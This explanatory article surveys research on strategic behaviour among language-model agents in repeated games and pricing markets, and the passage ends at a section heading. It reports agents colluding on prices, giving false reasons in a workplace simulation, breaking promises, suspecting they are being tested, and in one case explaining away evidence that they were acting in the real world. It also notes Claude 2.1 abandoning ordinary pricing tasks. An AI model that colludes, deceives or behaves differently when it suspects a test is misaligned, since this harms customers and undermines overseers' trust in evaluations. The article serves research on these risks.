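# Strategic behaviour that emerges among language-model agents in multi-agent games, and why it is treated as an alignment concern

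## Language-model agents, games and the ideas needed to follow the experiments

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three to eight AI agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and competed to sell them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could message one another privately. Without any message channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

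This kind of pricing is strategic behaviour, which means choosing actions based on how others will respond. Agents built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have fixed prices, bluffed, broken agreements, sabotaged rivals and made truces with them, often when their instructions didn't mention such behaviour. Researchers call it emergent when nobody asked for it and it arises from the model, the incentives and the other agents.

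Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which short computer programs repeatedly played a game called the prisoner's dilemma against each other. A simple entry called tit-for-tat, which cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move, did especially well. Later researchers trained learning algorithms on the same games, but they had to build each program for one particular game. A language model can read the rules of almost any game in plain English, so the same model can bargain in one experiment and set prices in the next. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) was an early study of how language models play such games.

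AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without unacceptable harm to others. People who work on it took an interest because a group of agents can do damage that tests of a single agent miss. In a cartel, every agent may be doing what its owner asked while customers pay higher prices. In August 2026, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. Anderson also found hardly any multi-agent tests in the system cards that developers publish with new models.

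### What an LLM agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness writes the prompts, tracks the state of the task, runs any tools and calls the model again after each action. An agent's apparent memory in a game is usually text that the harness pastes into the next prompt. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that behaviour depends on the model, the harness and the setting together, and that nobody can infer it from the model alone.

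*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes its prompts in full, so readers can follow a round between two agents step by step. The harness sends each model a text with a goal (maximise your total points), two actions with the uninformative names A0 and A1, and the points that each combination of actions earns. In the repeated version, the text also includes the results of up to three past rounds and the probability (80%) that another round will follow.

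Most of the models then write out private step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers can read but the other player can't. Each model ends with a line in a fixed format that gives each action a probability, for instance 0 for A0 and 100 for A1. Once the harness has both lines, it draws an action for each model from these probabilities, awards the points and adds the result to the record that both models will see next time.

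The two models are not directly connected. In a similar set-up, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran every agent in a separate session and had a coordinating program collect the moves, so that no agent could read another's reasoning or prompts. The agents therefore interact only through visible moves, or through messages where the experimenters allow them.

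### A prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The points are the payoffs, the score or profit that each player receives from an outcome. Here are those of Tewolde and colleagues, with the row player's points first:

| | Other plays A0 | Other plays A1 |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A0** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You play A1** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call A0 "cooperate" and A1 "defect", though the agents' prompts contain neither word. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. A player who cares only about points therefore defects in either case, and two such players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

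Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If one player switched to cooperation, their payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do. It can have any number of players. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues also ran, each player either keeps one point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. A player who contributes a point gets only half a point of it back, and so loses half a point whatever the others do. But if all three contribute, each finishes with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if they all keep theirs.

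When the game lasts a single round, recent models mostly defect, as this arithmetic implies they should. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, worked out its expected payoff as 2q + 1 − p, where p is its own probability of cooperating and q is the other player's. It noted that it controlled only p, and set p to zero. Of the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, only the oldest, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These results are little evidence of malice, because the experimenters had told the models to maximise their own points, and defecting does that.

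### When the threat of punishment sustains cooperation

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so a choice made now can be rewarded or punished later. The four payoffs are conventionally labelled with letters. T is the temptation, what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator (3 in the table). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a point in the next round is worth relative to a point now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round, which is how most of these experiments use it.

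Now let both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects today gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

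δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is a defector's immediate gain. The larger the later fall from T to P, the smaller the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At the 80% chance of another round that the agents faced, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points, while a single betrayal followed by punishment earns 7. At 30%, the figures are about 2.9 and 3.4, so betrayal earns more. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a market in which a seller earns 3 a round from good merchandise and could earn 4 once by passing off bad merchandise, after which the buyer never returns. Honesty is more profitable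 for the seller when the discount factor is above one quarter.

All of this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know that round 15 is the last, both should defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round 14, and so on back to the start. This argument is called backward induction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, always ran 15 rounds but never told the agents how many there would be. They first scored the agents' cooperation, which stayed between 89% and 95%, as a departure from the theory. They later withdrew that reading, because conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium when the ending is unknown.

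### Why theory cannot settle what agents will do

Cooperation can last when the punishment condition holds, but it isn't guaranteed. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of a classic result: if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, then players who expect enough future rounds can sustain it in equilibrium. But unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. The payoffs and the discount factor therefore don't determine which equilibrium two agents will reach, so researchers have to run the game to find out. In this prisoner's dilemma the six models averaged 1.77 points a round, much closer to the 2 of constant cooperation than to the 1 of constant defection.

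Even when game theory gives a single answer, models differ in how closely they follow it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play the same ten-round game (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0) and told them its length. Backward induction therefore calls for defection in every round. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer punish defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. It may have something like a settled preference for cooperation, or it may not have applied backward induction at all; Affonso can't tell which.

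Tewolde and colleagues varied the discount factor, expressed as the chance of another round, between 70% and 90% and saw little change in agents' behaviour when the same partners kept meeting. This doesn't contradict the theory, since every value lies well above the threshold of one half. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) provides a better test because it compared a wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99) in an endless game of donations. Most models, especially those that specialise in reasoning, cooperated more as the factor rose. Earlier models seem to have been less sensitive. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews research in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates more or less regardless of the discount factor.

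Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. A selfish player in a single round should therefore still defect, even after a promise to play A0. In a repeated game with several equilibria, talking can help the players settle on the same one. Anwar and Georgalos had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, with a threshold of 0.35 and an 80% chance of another round. The people cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% after a single chat before play. A player can also ignore its own proposal. In a vending-machine simulation that Vending Times (2026) describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

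### Instructed, role-assigned and emergent behaviour

Two agents can make identical moves for very different reasons, so interpreting the moves requires knowing what the experimenters told the agents. In the bidding game of Yao and colleagues, agents share a resource in proportion to their bids. One prompt explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and told the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited this. The agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues present this as a tendency to cooperate, but it is instructed behaviour, and is better evidence that the model can carry out a plan it was given.

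A player's role can also require a behaviour. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly receive the role of werewolf and must pass as innocent villagers, so an agent in that role has to mislead the others or lose. Zhang and colleagues count deception in Werewolf and the similar game Avalon among behaviours that nobody programmed in advance. That is fair for the particular lies, which the model invents, but the rules require some players to deceive. These games therefore measure how well a model deceives much better than they measure whether it would deceive unprompted.

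Behaviour is emergent when neither the instructions nor the role supplies the strategy, even if the agent has a goal. The sellers in Anthropic's market had profit as their goal, but the published account mentions no instruction to coordinate. Emergence is also a matter of degree. Defection in a one-round prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from the instruction to "maximise your points", while agents have to work out much more for themselves to establish a price floor among several competitors.

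This line can also be hard to draw from the prompt alone. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents reached supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the Nash equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, without being told to collude. They also found that changing a few innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions could substantially change how far prices rose above that equilibrium.

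## How neutral experiments are designed, and what they can prove

Fish and colleagues found that changing a few innocuous phrases can shift the prices that agents charge, so it matters what researchers mean when they call a set-up neutral. They use the word to describe the instructions, the wording and the way they interpret results, and a study can be neutral in one of these respects but far from neutral in another.

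### Three meanings of "neutral"

Instructions are neutral when they give an agent a goal but no tactic for reaching it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company workspace where AI agents divided up tasks on behalf of four employees. Most of these agents received little more than a request to handle the matter without waiting for approval. Two agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague called Bob, though one of those employees had to. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob (all built on open-weight models, which anyone can download), 107 gave false or misleading reasons without being asked to.

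The researchers did shape the situation by telling agents not to disclose private matters or hand the decision to someone else, and by having the agent chairing the discussion press for concrete reasons. An agent could still stay honest by refusing to explain or by conceding, but both options had drawbacks.

Wording is neutral when the labels carry no moral or legal associations, so an agent chooses "Option A" rather than "betray" or "join the cartel". Other parts of the prompt can still be less neutral. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) call their framing neutral because they used Option A and Option B and no moral language, but they also gave agents a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) call an agent "neutral" if it has no personality, but every agent still saw suggested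 settings, such as an attendance threshold of 0.5, for deciding when to use a shared resource. They concede that the types of behaviour they found may partly be artefacts of their wording.

Interpretation is neutral when researchers record what agents did and leave open why they did it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents decided how much of a 20-token allowance to put into a common pool. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if the promised and actual contributions differed by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25% of the promise. Anyone can repeat that calculation without guessing at motives. The word "liar" in the title implies an intent to deceive, which the calculation doesn't show, because an agent might also break a promise through an error or a change of plan.

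Huynh and colleagues use "intention" to mean a rule that turns the history of play into the next move, and they state that it doesn't imply genuine intentions. Even such rules are hard to identify. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) sorted ten-round games by the textbook strategy each most resembled, but 94.6% of the games labelled tit-for-tat matched none of the four candidate strategies exactly.

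### One game written as three prompts

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, presented the same payoffs with different stories. The table condenses two of their prompts and adds a version with no story for comparison.

| Version | What the agent reads before the payoffs |
|---|---|
| **Abstract** | You and another player each choose A or B, once, without communicating. Your goal is to score as many points as possible. |
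| **Business rivals** | You run a firm and will meet the head of another firm. Relations are neutral. Each of you chooses strategy C or D in advance, once. Your goal is the largest profit for your firm, measured in points. |
| **Friends** | You and a friend each choose between two codes of conduct, C or D, once. Your goal is the choice that most benefits the friendship and fits your values, measured in points. |

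The payoffs are identical in all three versions. If both players choose the cooperative option (A or C), each gets 5 points. If both choose the other option, each gets 3. If they differ, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a player who cares only about points should defect in every version.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two prompts payoff-equivalent if they present the same actions and payoffs apart from a change of labels. The business and friends prompts meet this definition, but the points stand for profit in one and for the good of a friendship in the other, so an agent that cooperates with its friend may simply be pursuing the goal in its prompt. The letters C and D aren't neutral either, since they are the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect" in the game theory that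 models were trained on.

### What happens when the payoffs stay fixed

Lorè and Heydari ran each combination of game and story 300 times. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so the figures here are approximate. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated with the business rival and cooperated with the friend 98.7% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-2 cooperated 3.3% of the time with the rival and 91.3% with the friend, and GPT-3.5 cooperated 8.7% and 32.3% of the time, respectively.

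In another game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, GPT-4 always cooperated under both stories. Across all five stories in the study, the payoffs influenced its choices more than the story did. The models tested are long out of date, and they had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) later automated this kind of comparison in *FAIRGAME*, with software that fills one game template with different models, languages and personalities. They collected 72,000 decisions from four models in five languages. In the prisoner's dilemma, penalties were generally lower in English, which indicates more cooperation, and stayed high in Mandarin and Vietnamese.

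Huynh and colleagues extended the software and found that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. In their three-player public goods game, cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, although each curve averages only six to ten runs. They also noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with very small payoffs, seemed to misread the scoring and maximise its penalties instead of minimising them, which looks just like committed defection.

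Han and colleagues designed a test in which theory predicts exactly no effect. They multiplied every payoff by the same positive number λ, which changes the units and nothing else. The condition for sustaining cooperation in an endless game, for instance, stays the same because λ cancels:

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

Their games lasted ten rounds, and the agents knew it, so backward induction calls for constant defection at every scale. Five models played 10,000 games in self-play, meaning that both players were copies of the same model. The scale ran from 0.01 to 1,000, and cooperation moved with it:

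| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times, and gaps as large as the observed ones almost never appeared.

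The largest shifts came when the payoffs were fractions. This helps reconcile the result with *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), in which multiplying the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Han and colleagues also found no consistent pattern when they raised payoffs above their usual size. Models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from several others.

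Personality instructions had even stranger effects. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when their prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen3 did so at every scale, by 91 percentage points at those two and 68 at the others. Han and colleagues verified that the software scored the games correctly, but note that this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma.

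They also found that the Arabic and Chinese prompt templates contradict themselves, describing the payoffs as penalties and then telling the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues had copied these templates unchanged from FAIRGAME, so the same flaw may explain part of the earlier language differences. Huynh and colleagues attribute the high rate of constant defection in Arabic to "Linguistic-Cultural Priming", but the contradictory goal sentence is a more mundane and quite plausible explanation. This flaw wouldn't explain the Vietnamese results, because the Vietnamese template doesn't contain it.

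### Why neutral is not a zero point

Even a neutral prompt puts some pressure on a model, because an agent has to have a goal. An instruction to treat profit as the top priority, for example, also implies that customers, rivals and the law come second. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game built to measure deception, every agent has to maximise its score and one of them holds secret information, which makes dishonesty a rational strategy. The researchers acknowledge this, and reply that a deceptive act is just as deceptive when it is rational. That seems right, but the experiment measures how readily a model deceives when deceiving can raise its score, rather than its general inclination to deceive.

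An experiment without a story can still push models toward particular choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared realistic scenarios with and without explicit numerical payoffs. Across 14 models, adding the numbers raised the share of Nash equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. It also cut the share of choices that were best for everyone by 10.6 points. When models saw 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs with no story, they chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time on average.

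The researchers think visible payoffs activate a more self-interested way of reasoning, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between this and two other explanations. A bare matrix could lead a model to defect because it resembles textbook exercises in which defection is the correct answer. Or the numbers may make the incentives easier to understand, in which case results from the realistic version would understate how selfishly a model acts once it has worked them out.

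Researchers also cannot measure an instruction's effect on one model and subtract it from the results of others. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that identical instructions to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions.

Filler text can be hard to treat as a neutral control. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had agents play a series of games and gave them written lessons between games. Agents given strategic lessons averaged 154 tokens in the final game. Agents who played the same series with generic lessons, such as "Consider your options carefully", averaged 251. A control group that played only the final game averaged 212. The generic-lesson group may have done better than the control group because of the lessons or because it had played the earlier games.

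A single well-documented case in a neutral experiment is good evidence that a behaviour can arise without anyone asking for it. Claims about causes need at least two prompts that differ in one respect. Researchers can then compare the results without needing a perfectly neutral baseline. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) demonstrates this approach by presenting one payoff matrix in standard, moralised and risk-focused language, and by showing the history of play as either a table or a narrative. Claims about how often a behaviour occurs are the weakest, because the rate depends on the combination of model, prompt and game.

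### Do the agents just recognise a test?

Even so, the agents may know they are in an experiment, or may be acting out a part that the prompt suggests, and there is decent evidence for both possibilities. Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation. The models cooperated about as often as before, and identified the disguised game when asked directly. In another variation, the researchers gave the agents the identities of famous people. "Adolf Hitler" consistently betrayed and "Mahatma Gandhi" consistently cooperated, though both faced the same payoffs.

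Recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it. Buscemi and colleagues also varied how much the players stood to gain from cooperating, and all four models cooperated more, on average, when the gain was larger. A memorised rule to defect in a prisoner's dilemma would not produce that pattern. A model that can name the game when asked also may not have recognised it while playing.

It is also unclear which way test recognition would bias the results. *Four Bridges* expects a model that suspects a test to behave less covertly, which would make the paper's measured rates too low. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, allows for either effect. Safety training might make a suspicious model more careful, but a model might be less restrained if it believes nothing is at stake.

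There is little direct evidence on whether agents act differently when they suspect a test. In the workplace simulation of Taraz and colleagues, agents often wrote that they might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that models extremely rarely voiced such suspicion, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Neither finding shows whether suspicion changed what the agents did. An experiment could show this by randomly assigning agents to believable and unbelievable versions of the same scenario.

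*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes the ideal test as one in which the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested or deployed. Abstract matrix games fall far short of this standard. An office task with messages and calendars comes closer but still falls short, since the agents often suspect they are being tested.

What seems to me the most persuasive reply is that believing a situation is unreal doesn't make an agent harmless.

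Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet, with real people. If deployed agents can make that mistake, how agents behave when they think they are in a game is relevant to safety. The sceptic's objection still applies to claims about motives and to any attempt to infer rates in deployment from rates in the laboratory.

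### What private reasoning can prove

An agent's private reasoning can provide evidence of its motive by showing that a fact or plan appeared in its text before it acted. If an agent writes that it will promise cooperation and then defect, and does both, the case for deliberate deception is strong.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Taraz and colleagues could identify many false claims without reading the agents' reasoning. For example, one employee had admitted in a private message that she was unprepared for a task, so her agent contradicted its own information if it said she was especially suited to it. When the researchers did read the reasoning, they found that agents often acknowledged the evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. They call this motivated reasoning. It makes lying harder to prove, though colleagues who read the agent's claim are misled either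 way. The researchers define deception by behaviour and treat the reasoning only as supporting "snapshots", because what a model writes isn't always a faithful account of how it reached a decision. The closed models in their study also didn't expose their raw reasoning.

A mismatch between words and actions can also be a mistake. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one game, a Claude agent proposed that both players choose Option B, the cooperative move, and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, a Claude agent described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A was defection. The second case looks more like confusion about the labels than deception, but someone who saw only the promise and the move might count both as deception.

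There is a more rigorous way to check whether a model's stated beliefs explain its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed it on medical diagnosis tasks. They first ask a model for the probability p that a patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, they give it the same case and ask what it would do. They then compare both answers with the patient's true state, θ, and apply two tests:

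- Once p is known, the action a should carry no further information about θ. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and treats half of them. If the treated half turn out to be ill more often, the model was using information that it left out of its stated belief.
- Actions should shift in the right direction as p rises. If q(a|p) is the probability of choosing action a at belief p, and d(a) is how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, then the sum of q(a|p) × d(a) over all actions should not fall as p increases.

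The second test is necessary because a model that answered and acted at random would pass the first. For both tests, researchers must assume that the model has some consistent set of values, but they do not need to know what those values are.

The models' stated beliefs imperfectly summarized the information in their decisions, but the gap was small for the strongest models. Researchers could run the same procedure in a game by asking an agent for the probability that a rival will cooperate, then comparing the answer with the agent's own move and the rival's actual move. The results from diagnosis don't show what researchers would find in a game. A model that passed both tests would have given a credible account of what it expected, but not of why it wanted to win.

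Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, examined what models represented internally as they moved around simple grid worlds. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it, so a bad move didn't always mean that the agent lacked the facts. The researchers also inserted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another, then forced the model to act. The action followed the inserted text, which suggests that written reasoning can influence what an agent does.

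A good way to test an agent's stated reasoning is to change something it mentions and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the full set of games with strategic lessons, Madmoun and Lahlou classified 62% of reasoning samples as "learned pessimism", in which agents expected betrayal because of what had happened in earlier games. With generic lessons, the figure fell below 5% and payoffs rose by 63.5%. This shift in behaviour supports the agents' own explanation far better than quotations alone would. However, 83% of the samples with generic lessons were stock reasoning or role-play, which explains little about any particular decision.

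### Checks for reading a study

- **Read the whole prompt.** Look for personalities, optional hints and goal sentences, including those in translated versions. A study that doesn't publish its prompts can't support a claim that the behaviour was emergent.
- **Work out the best move under the stated goal.** If the behaviour follows almost directly from "maximise your score", the result is mainly about incentives and competence.
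- **Look for a comparison that changes one thing.** Useful ones keep the payoffs fixed and change the labels, story or scale, or remove the reason to misbehave.
- **Check that the agents understood the game.** Confusing penalties with rewards, or one option with the other, can pass for selfishness or deceit.
- **Find out how actions became labels.** A word like "deception" should come with a stated rule and a comparison with human judgement. *Four Bridges* used a panel of three models as judges, and people checked the categories on only 24 runs.
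- **Count games, and look at each model separately.** The 200,000 decisions of Han and colleagues come from 10,000 games, and decisions within a game aren't independent. Averaging their five models also hid much of the effect, because some became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

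## Price collusion without communication

Pricing experiments have an advantage over experiments with most other games because economists can calculate what two competing firms would charge in a given market and what a single owner of both would charge. Researchers can then compare the agents' prices with these two figures. Explaining why the agents set those prices is much harder, and one disagreement in the field is whether high prices alone count as collusion.

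### A market with two sellers

In Bertrand competition, firms set their prices at the same time and customers then decide where to buy. In the repeated version, firms do this every round after seeing all earlier prices. If the products are identical, the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The main experiments use products that differ slightly, so a seller who charges more still keeps some customers.

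Economists often describe such customers with a formula called logit demand. If two firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)].

Here a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. When μ is small, customers readily switch to a cheaper product. The 100 only sets the scale and can be read as 100 potential customers per round. The standard experiment uses a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each unit costs the seller c = 1.

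If both firms charge 1.473, e^((2 − 1.473)/0.25) is about 8.23, so each firm sells 100 × 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1), or 47.1 units. With a margin of 0.473 per unit, each earns a profit of 22.3.

This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. A firm that raises its price earns more per sale but makes fewer sales, and for logit demand the two effects balance when

p − c = μ/(1 − s),

where s is the firm's share of the 100 customers. With s = 0.471, the right-hand side is 0.25/0.529, which gives the margin of 0.473 again.

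A single owner of both firms would charge more. When one product's price rises, some of its customers switch to the other product, so the owner loses only those who stop buying altogether. The condition therefore becomes p − c = μ/(1 − 2s), which gives a price of about 1.925 for both products and a profit of 33.75 from each. Customers then pay 31% more than at the Nash price, and the number who buy anything drops from 94 to 73.

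### The temptation to undercut

If two separate firms both charge 1.925, either can earn more by undercutting the other. Its most profitable price is then about 1.66, which wins 62 of the 100 customers.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.662 | 1.925 | 41.17 | 20.08 |

The profits come in the same order as the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting gains 7.42 for one round. If the rival then charges the Nash price forever, the undercutter loses 11.46 in every later round. By the punishment condition for repeated games, the high price can last if the discount factor δ is at least

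(41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29) = 7.42/18.88 ≈ 0.39.

The agents need little patience to sustain the high price. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a common choice in these experiments, holding the high price is worth 675 in total, compared with 465 for cheating once. But charging the Nash price in every round is also an equilibrium.

### Q-learning and the doubts about it

Before language models could play this game, economists tried it with simpler programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last round's two prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, this makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and each is an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation.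 After every round the program revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The weight w was 0.15 in the main experiment. The programs choose prices at random at first, then choose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

Calvano and colleagues found that the programs earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the Nash profit to the joint monopoly profit. They then tested whether a threat of punishment kept prices high by forcing one trained program to undercut the other for a single round. From a starting price of 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut earned less than it would have without undercutting. After small cuts, both programs set prices below the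 original cut price, which makes little sense unless the drop is a punishment.

The programs also responded to patience much as theory predicts. When δ was 0.35, just below the threshold, their extra profit fell to 16%.

Economists doubted that this mattered outside the laboratory, partly because it took so long. At a typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but pointed out that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software offline. Offline training is of limited help, however. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering.

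Q-learning programs may also be easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) trained a program of the same type, stopped its learning, and matched it with an attacker that mapped its response to every price. The attacker found its best sequence of prices in fewer than 1,500 rounds, then earned 0.363 a round, against 0.229 for the program. A program that resumes training can recover its profit, but few firms would want to depend on that. *Artificial Collusion* argues that firms would have to adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same moment, and keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. That much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

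### What the language-model agents see

A language model is already trained, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish and colleagues therefore ran the same market with GPT-4, collecting their main data in December 2023 and January 2024. They had first tested five models in a market with no competitor, where only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, writing that pricing advice might take advantage of consumers.

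In each round, an agent reads its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of up to 100 past rounds. The record contains both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agent also gets two files that it wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is a program, and it can't send messages (agents that can behave differently).

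The files are the agent's only memory apart from the market record. With no competitor, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped them after every round.

Fish and colleagues published a sample prompt in which both sellers were charging $1.80 by round 9, well above the Nash price of $1.47. At that price, the agent sold 40.83 units and earned $32.66. The sample isn't from the main experiment, and its instructions contain an extra line telling the agent to watch the competitor closely.

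In the main experiment, the opening paragraph of the prompt was the only part that varied between treatments:

| Prefix | What it tells the agent |
|---|---|
| **P0** | Help a user set a price. The "TOP PRIORITY" is to maximise the user's profit in the long run. |
| **P1** | P0, plus: explore many pricing strategies, but "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". |
| **P2** | P0, plus: explore many strategies, including risky or aggressive ones; remember that pricing below the competitor usually sells more; settle on a strategy only when confident that it is the most profitable. |

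None of the instructions mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars, but an agent could read the last clause of P1 as a warning against price cuts, while P2 nearly recommends them. High prices are more telling under P2 because the agents reached them despite a hint to compete.

### Prices and profits

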